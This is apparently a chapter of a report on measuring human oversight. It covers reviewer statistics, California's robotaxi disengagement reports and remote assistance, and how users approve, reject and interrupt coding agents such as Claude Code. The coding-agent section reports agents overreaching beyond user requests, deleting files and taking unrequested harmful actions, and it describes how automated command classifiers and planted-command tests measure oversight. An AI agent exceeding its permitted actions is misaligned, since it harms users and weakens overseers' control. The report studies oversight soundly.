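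Counts from additional reviewers can sometimes replace an audit. Lewis and Torgerson explain that three tests on one population produce seven independent counts, just enough to estimate the amount of disease and two accuracy figures for each test. An agency could get the same seven counts by having three reviewers judge the same drafts separately. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, and three people reading the same fluent draft could easily all miss the same omission. Planting known errors measures the catch rate more directly.

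Even a well-measured catch rate may not carry over to other work. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy is specific to the population in which it was measured. A referee who catches nearly every wrong citation may miss nearly every document the tool failed to read, so the referee's overall catch rate depends on which mistakes the tool makes.

### Spotting errors and being ready to reject

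Ben and Carla both let most errors through, but they need different remedies. Carla could start reading the drafts. Ben already reads them, and telling him to be stricter would not help much. Signal detection theory explains why, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

Suppose the reviewer judges how suspicious each draft looks and overrides any that exceed a certain cut-off, which psychologists call the criterion. Wrong drafts tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but some wrong drafts look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer's ability to tell the two groups apart is the distance between them in how suspicious they look, which psychologists call sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). The reviewer's general readiness to reject drafts depends on where they put the cut-off.

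The usual formulas, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also use, become the following when the task is to spot wrong outputs:

d′ = Z(catch rate) − Z(false-override rate)

criterion = −½ × [Z(catch rate) + Z(false-override rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Ana's d′ is 3.8, Ben's is 0.5 and Carla's is 0. A higher criterion means more reluctance to reject, and Ben's and Carla's criteria are almost the same, at 1.5 and 1.6. The Seoul doctors had a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of −0.9, so they were very willing to dismiss warnings but had some ability to tell which ones mattered. Those two figures are rough because there were only 28 relevant warnings.

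If Ben's manager tells him to be stricter, he can lower his cut-off, but the overlap between correct and wrong drafts stays the same. To catch half of the 200 wrong drafts, he would also have to reject about 247 of the 800 correct ones. His override rate would rise from 5% to 35%, which someone who treats overrides as a sign of control might see as an improvement, but his office would make many more wrong decisions than before. Ben needs better access to the evidence, better training or more time, which can raise d′.

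Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this distinction to analyse more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and recognizing deepfake videos. When a person's own answer conflicted with the AI's, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, and 66% of the time if the AI was right and they were wrong. Put into the formula, these averages give a d′ of only about 0.4, which means the high catch rate came mainly from a general tendency to reject advice.

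How readily a reviewer should reject an AI's advice depends on which of them is usually right. In one of the ten sets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that these people could have done much better by accepting more of the AI's advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Their best override rate was lower than their actual one, though a lower rate would have made them look less involved.

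*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates losses caused by relying on it too much or too little from losses that occur because the person cannot tell the cases apart.

The way a tool presents its output can also move a person's cut-off. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence had about the same cut-off as people working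 alone. In a criminal investigation, Benk and Miller's example, a lower cut-off would mean more false accusations and fewer missed suspects, a change that an accuracy score would not show.

Reviewers may not know how well they are doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents on a set of tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Ben may well feel as sure of his work as Ana does of hers, and a record of how busy he was would not show how well he reviewed.

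### Agreement by chance

When the tool and the reviewer both answer yes or no, the agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate. Ana, Ben and Carla all agree with their tools 95% of the time, so reporting agreement instead of overrides adds no information. Reporting agreement can also make two unrelated sets of decisions look closely connected.

Suppose a machine approves 99% of claims at random, and a reviewer who never sees its answers also approves 99% at random. Out of 10,000 claims, we would expect both to approve 9,801, both to reject one, and the two to disagree on 198. They would agree on 98.02% of claims, even though neither decision depended on the claim or on the other decision.

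Kappa, the measure of agreement from the medication audits, is meant to correct for this. The version for two raters, Cohen's kappa, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond kappa* gives chance agreement as the product of the two approval rates plus the product of the two rejection rates. Here that is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.02%. The observed agreement is the same, so kappa is zero.

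When one answer dominates, a single claim can change kappa sharply. Suppose the machine and the reviewer each reject one of 100 claims. If they reject the same claim, kappa is 1. If they reject different claims, they still agree on 98 of the 100, but kappa is −0.01, slightly worse than chance.

The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two pairs of raters, each of which agrees on 85% of cases. Kappa is 0.70 for the pair who say yes about half the time and 0.32 for the pair who say yes in 85% to 90% of cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem tends to arise once one answer makes up more than about 60% of cases, which would include most offices that approve nearly everything. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement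 in radiological studies*, conclude that kappa values from different studies cannot be reliably compared. The same would apply to kappa values from two offices with different approval rates.

Some researchers therefore use an alternative to kappa called AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had an AI and human experts check data analyses for major errors. Most analyses passed, so the researchers used AC1 instead of kappa. The AI matched the majority of the experts on 28 of 40 analyses, which gave an AC1 of 0.52.

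However, AC1 is a poor choice for detecting nominal involvement. For the machine and reviewer who approve 99% of claims at random, AC1 is 0.98. Kappa is more useful here because it is zero, which reflects that their decisions are unrelated. Calculating agreement separately for each answer is even clearer, a remedy that Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein. The random pair then agree 99% of the time on approvals but only 1% of the time on rejections, where a person's judgment would have shown.

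No version of these statistics can rule out that the reviewer is copying the tool. A reviewer who signs every draft unread has an agreement rate of 100% and, as long as the tool approves some cases and denies others, a kappa of 1. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes a related point about accuracy, which is that people who merely comply with a reliable system will usually be right.

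People can't copy a machine's output if they answer before seeing it and can't change their answers afterwards. Berger and colleagues tested such an arrangement by recombining answers people had given without AI. If the first person and the AI agreed, their answer stood. If they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But people and machines can get the same cases wrong. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time.

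## What did California's robotaxi disengagement reports measure?

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. The state measured takeovers against miles driven because a drive has no fixed number of chances to override. The figure people usually took from the reports was miles per disengagement.

California's regulation *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For a test car with no driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. A driver switching the system off at the end of a shift did not count as a disengagement.

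Any company with a testing permit had to report disengagements each year, whether or not the permit required a driver in the car. The report gave each car's autonomous miles for each month. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, and who or what initiated it: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. A company carrying paying customers under a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements from that service.

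California's Department of Motor Vehicles released the last annual disengagement reports in February 2026. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), it put the total at over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 and said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

### Maturity and control

Many people compared companies anyway, because miles per disengagement looks like a measure of how mature the technology is. For 2017, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported 63 disengagements, or one every 5,596 miles, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* gives totals of 507,126 miles and 2,304 disengagements for the dozen companies that drove that year. Without Waymo, the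 others averaged one disengagement about every 69 miles. A gap that large probably reflects a difference in the technology.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that the self-driving company Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, as it prepared to launch a robotaxi service with Uber. Nuro's software may have got worse, or the company may have started testing it on harder streets.

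Miles per disengagement can also be taken as a sign of human control, since each disengagement by a driver shows that somebody was watching the road and acted. But who initiated the disengagement matters a great deal here. When the technology did, the car detected a problem and handed over control, whereas a driver who initiated one had noticed something the car missed or was handling badly, which is the harder task that Gaube and colleagues call error detection. The reports recorded who initiated each disengagement, but miles per disengagement counts both kinds together.

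### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Companies chose where to test, and that choice affected their disengagement rates. Suppose two companies use identical software that needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 500 miles downtown, and each company drives 100,000 miles. The company that does 90% of its driving on freeways will have 29 disengagements, or one about every 3,400 miles. The company that does 90% of its driving downtown will have 181, or one about every 550 miles, so its rate will look about six times worse even though it may be learning more.

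Companies also had to judge which takeovers to report, because the rule covered a driver's takeover only when safe operation "requires" it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule much more broadly than its wording does, as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode," including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies could therefore have read the rule differently in good faith.

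A disengagement rate, like an override rate, depends on both how often the machine goes wrong and how readily the driver steps in. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, but its testing will probably be safer. A driver who is watching television, as Uber's driver was before the fatal crash in Tempe, initiates no disengagements, so inattention improves the company's figure while making a crash more likely.

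The reports also left out most of what some companies were doing. They excluded simulation, driving on private roads or in other states, and any system below Level 3, the point on the industry's scale at which a car can drive without constant supervision. In 2017 Waymo drove nearly two million autonomous miles nationwide, and less than a fifth of them counted toward its California figure. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year running. Tesla therefore had no disengagement rate, although it had been running a robotaxi service in Texas since June 2025.

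The reports excluded commercial driving, which mattered more as robotaxis spread. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, gives Waymo's mileage as 61.5 million between 2023 and September 2025. Over the last three reporting years, all companies together drove about 23 million test miles in the state. Even if Waymo had driven all of them, the reports would have left out more than half of its driving.

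Test mileage fell from over 9 million miles to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and then doubled. About an eighth of the miles were driverless in 2024, and nearly half were in 2025. The statewide figures for those two years therefore describe quite different activities, because a driverless car has no one in the driver's seat to take over out of caution.

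Developers had complained about the reports for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) describes their view that disengagements were not a relevant or accurate measure of technical progress. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they were largely right. The case for the reports was that no better data was public. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog argued that people could find out what companies were doing on public roads only because of California's rules.

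### Replaying takeovers in simulation

To learn whether a takeover prevented anything, we need to know what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Waymo estimates this by replaying each takeover in simulation, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes.

The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over. It runs the software version the car was using that day on the recorded sensor data to find the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. That path is then checked for overlap with the recorded path of any other road user.

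An overlap does not always mean there would have been a crash, because the other person might have reacted. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. In the replay the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind appears to drive into it because it never had to brake in real life. So whenever paths overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the severity from what was hit, how fast and at what angle.

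Schwall and colleagues used simulation to study driver takeovers during 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained drivers aboard. They found that 29 takeovers probably prevented contact. Over the same miles, plus 65,000 driverless ones, the cars had 18 actual contacts, 14 of which involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind. In the eight most serious events, real or simulated, an airbag deployed or would have been expected to, and drivers had averted five of these.

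Replaying disengagements gives much better evidence of human control than counting them, because it identifies particular occasions on which the outcome depended on a person. Those occasions were rare, since more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact when replayed.

That percentage also helps show how much the disengagement rate depends on the definition of a disengagement. Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of autonomous mode, and say that only a tiny fraction relate to safety. If the 99.9% describes the same year's driving, the 29 contacts imply at least 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Under California's narrower definition, Waymo had reported one every 5,596 miles for 2017. The years and the roads differ, but the definition probably accounts for much of the gap.

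Many takeovers were routine, and a driver who sees a truck drifting towards the car can't wait to find out whether it would have stopped. A takeover may also have been justified if its replay ends in a near miss, which Waymo analyses separately. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 99.9% of takeovers were mistakes.

The method also has weaknesses, and Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. For the published results, they used a model in which other people always react the same way to the same event, although a distracted driver brakes later than an alert one. A different model could turn some near misses into contacts, or the reverse. The model is also Waymo's own, and Waymo decided to publish the results.

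### Help that is not a disengagement

When a robotaxi meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can contact a person in an office, who looks through the car's cameras and might answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle. The industry calls this remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers or brakes the car in real time. The autonomous mode stays on during remote assistance, so no disengagement occurs.

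In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, chief executive of the General Motors-owned robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time on average, and the company told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, as Gizmodo reported. At that rate, a car could drive 5,000 miles without a disengagement and still have 1,000 to 1,250 sessions with a person. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. That ratio is consistent with Vogt's figures, since 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time would keep one assistant busy for 80% of a shift.

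A car may start one of these sessions without being stuck. Cruise said its cars often started them proactively, and Waymo says its cars send requests for context even when they could confidently proceed. The number of sessions therefore depends on how cautiously engineers have programmed the car, much as the number of disengagements depends on how cautious the driver is.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance, and in what proportion of sessions human input changed the vehicle's plan. That proportion would have been a better measure of human influence than any disengagement rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, states that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses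 to Request for Information*).

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. The small number of agents per car doesn't show that the cars rarely need help, because sessions can be very short. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about one hour for every 340 miles driven. If a request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, the staff could handle one about every three miles.

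In its reply to Markey, Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial, saying its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers, and it withheld the frequency as a trade secret. It also said the testing firm TÜV SÜD had audited its programme in 2025 and checked, among other things, that the agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit helps establish what agents are allowed to do, but not how often the cars need them.

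Tesla gives its staff more power. It said in a March 2026 letter that remote operators can change a car's path or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they may drive the car themselves, but they can take over only when it is going 2 mph or slower and can drive it no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but it says they have used the tool only in training.

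People disagree about whether advice amounts to control. Waymo stresses that its cars can reject any suggestion. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that the support staff are in practice drivers. Markey's office cites a case from federal crash investigators that gives his view some support. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The assistant did not operate the brakes, but a correct answer would presumably have prevented the violation.

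However, Waymo's agents do not watch the cars for mistakes, so they can influence only the situations in which a car requests help. If a car makes an error without registering uncertainty, they will not see it. A safety driver who is ready to brake might catch such an error, and safety drivers seem to have prevented some crashes this way over the Phoenix miles.

### What replaced the reports

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules that abolished disengagement reports. The department explained that it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of a system's safety, and it accepted the industry's argument that many of them happen for discretionary or routine reasons. Companies now report the following, with the type of permit determining which measures apply, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

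| Measure | What counts | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance stops the system from driving reliably | Test cars with a driver; Level 3 cars in commercial use |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless test cars; commercial robotaxis |
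| Hard braking | A car driving itself loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars, with or without a driver |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven, as the denominator for the other measures | All |

Companies must also report collisions, and from July 2026 they must pass on notices that police officers issue when a car appears to break a traffic law. Monthly reporting for test cars began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports on commercial cars were due by 30 September.

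These are mostly better measures of the machine. They cover commercial robotaxis, which the old reports left out, and the braking threshold is a physical quantity, so it depends little on a company's judgment. Hard braking matters because a car that stops without warning may be hit from behind. The Assembly's briefing cites research finding that 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, and the reports will count braking for a child the same way as braking for a plastic bag.

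Immobilizations include only cases where remote assistance was not enough and someone had to drive or collect the car. If an assistant's suggestion gets a blocked car moving again, that doesn't count as an immobilization. The definition may also miss some serious disruptions. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and waited 53 minutes on one of those calls. The briefing gives this as an example of immobilization, but it also says the cars eventually finished their trips. Any car that did so without someone driving it would not meet the definition.

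The rules also require remote staff to be able to immobilize a car and bring it to a controlled stop, and from July 2026 companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these are requirements for causal power, and companies must meet them even if nobody ever uses that power.

The biggest loss is the record of test drivers acting on their own judgment. A takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure. Companies must report the time, place and cause of each failure, but no longer have to say who initiated the takeover. Suppose a test car is working normally when another driver cuts across its path, and the safety driver steers clear. The old rule counted this as a disengagement that safety required, but it is probably not a system failure under the new rule, since nothing malfunctioned. If the safety driver also brakes hard, that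 doesn't count either, because the car was no longer driving itself.

Waymo's replays suggest that these takeovers are the most worth knowing about. Nearly all of the 47 real and simulated contacts around Phoenix involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user. Most of the 29 takeovers that probably prevented a contact would therefore appear in California's new reports only as miles driven.

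## What do approvals and interruptions show about people's control of AI coding agents?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer until it finishes the task or stops for help. A person can supervise it by watching and stepping in, as a safety driver does with a test car. The agent can also pause before each action until the person approves, much as Nevada's rulings wait for the referee's signature. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, allows both kinds of supervision, and Anthropic has published figures on how users approve, refuse and interrupt its actions.

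Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes the choices Claude Code gives its users. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the user approves or refuses each one. In plan mode, it studies the project and writes a plan without changing the code. The user can approve the plan, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier checks actions in place of the user, and in bypass mode almost everything runs unchecked. Users can also write standing rules that allow or forbid particular commands, and can interrupt the agent while it works.

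Refusing a command is an override, and sending back a plan is usually closer to an edit. In both cases the agent has stopped and is waiting for an answer. But to interrupt an agent while it is working, the user has to notice that something is wrong.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they use automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

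Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people are still in control, because oversight only requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters."

The rise in interruptions is some evidence that users are paying attention, because it is hard to interrupt an agent without looking at it. But interruptions could rise without users becoming more vigilant. Someone who is asked to approve every command can refuse a bad one at the prompt. Once they turn the prompts off, they can only interrupt, so they might catch half as many mistakes as before and still interrupt more often. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

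The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Because the company reports approvals and interruptions separately, we can't tell whether the users who turned off the prompts were the ones who interrupted.

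Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns.

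Other studies differ on how much developers monitor agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, though they gave it small tasks that left little to watch. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. The two findings can both be true, since a person may be willing to interrupt an agent but seldom watch it.

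Records of real sessions suggest that interruptions are only a small part of how people steer coding agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent's work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. Counting these replies as interventions makes the rate about ten times higher. The developers were early adopters, and an AI model classified their replies, so the exact figure may not hold for other users.

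People can push back often and still miss the mistakes that matter most. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code as when they shared the writing with it. Yet a code scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the code the agents wrote almost alone, against 0.15 in the shared code. The two groups may have been building different things. But people probably object most to faults they can see, such as a button that does nothing, and a program can have a security flaw even when it seems to work.

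In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervene. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Interruptions are therefore better evidence that people control what the agent builds than that they would stop it from doing damage.

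Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the rise among the company's customers, because the staff figure counts interventions per session and the customer figure counts them per turn. For example, a session of 100 turns with interruptions in 5% of them has five, while a session of 40 longer turns with interruptions in 8% has about three. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success figure covers only the hardest category.

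### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. The company concluded that many users approve commands by reflex and examine plans more closely.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users review commands carelessly. Most commands are routine, such as listing files or running tests. If only 1% were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93%, but the increase could come from safer commands as easily as from less careful users.

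The 39% is also less dramatic than it looks, because rejecting a plan in Claude Code means asking for a better one. A user who sends a plan back twice and approves the third version has rejected two plans out of three without abandoning the task. People also tend to enter plan mode on purpose, presumably because they want to discuss the approach. Plans give them more to disagree with, since a plan can be safe and workable but still not what the user had in mind.

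Even so, people probably do examine plans more closely, because a plan tells them more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information. Most prompts in products show only a raw one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A user who sees only that line has causal power, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, but very little epistemic access.

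Users say their attention to permission requests varies. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, people could approve hundreds of harmless commands with little scrutiny and still stop the rare dangerous one.

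The 97% also leaves out every action for which users had already switched the prompt off. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As a share of all the actions users could have chosen to review, refusals would be well under 3%.

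Users may turn on automatic approval out of exhaustion, even though the setting looks like a deliberate choice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. Some did so to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. For much the same reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

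### One dangerous command

To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

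This was a planted error, and the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran its automatic check on the same commands, and the check blocked 89%. The company's counts of where the two disagreed are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

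The 110 commands that got past both the automated check and the testers suggest that a person would have added little as a second line of defence. If the testers had reviewed whatever the check allowed, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure is imprecise because it comes from only six refusals, but the commands the check missed don't seem to have been easy for people to catch.

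Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Approval may well have become a habit, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

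The low catch rate may not apply to people working on their own projects. A tester loses nothing by approving the deletion of a database in a practice environment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so the testers' approvals may partly reflect a reasonable belief that nothing bad could happen. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The catch rate among working developers could be a good deal higher than 13.6%, though it would be surprising if it were high enough to be a reliable safeguard.

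Anthropic was also making the case for replacing the prompts with its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused during the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. As evidence that the check is useful in practice, Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

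The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The users were doing their own work, so this comparison is more realistic than the experiment. But they chose which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm. The sample included only flagged sessions, so the percentages do not show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

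In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. But he points out that the automatic check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

People can do much better than 13.6% when the task is easier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of this overreach, slightly more than an automated reviewer did. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas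 Anthropic's testers had to find a single bad command among dozens of ordinary ones.

### After automatic checking became the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. The classifier now reviews commands that users used to approve themselves. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, the agent stopped to ask them in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

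Some developers now exercise control mainly before the agent starts work, by deciding what it should build and how. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers describe putting their effort into a detailed plan so that they can stop monitoring the agent and wait, sometimes for days. Unlike the developers in Anthropic's February study, they neither approve actions nor watch for trouble.

How much control users gain by approving a plan depends on whether the agent follows it. When Claude Code presents a finished plan, users can choose an option that both approves it and switches to auto mode, so they may make no further decisions until the work is done. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and some checked the plan instead of the code. A high rejection rate for plans is decent evidence that people shape the work,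 but it can't show whether they would notice the agent departing from a plan they had approved.

People can also settle decisions in advance through permission settings, but Yan's experiment shows how this can fail. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people had approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 had run automatically. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had no rules and decided on each action separately.

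A firmer setting limits what the agent can access, so that a mistaken approval does less harm. Willison says he wants to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause damage. Such a restriction might never be counted as an intervention, because the person exercises control once, when deciding what the agent may access.

The remaining check is to review the final code, but that cannot replace approving commands, because the finished code may contain no trace of an agent reading a password file or deleting a customer's data along the way. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code were hardly more careful about actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.

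Wu and colleagues also looked at whether developers who give agents more autonomy make up for it by being careful elsewhere. These developers tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. These habits are self-reported, but the findings are evidence against the idea that developers who approve less carefully generally compensate in some other way.

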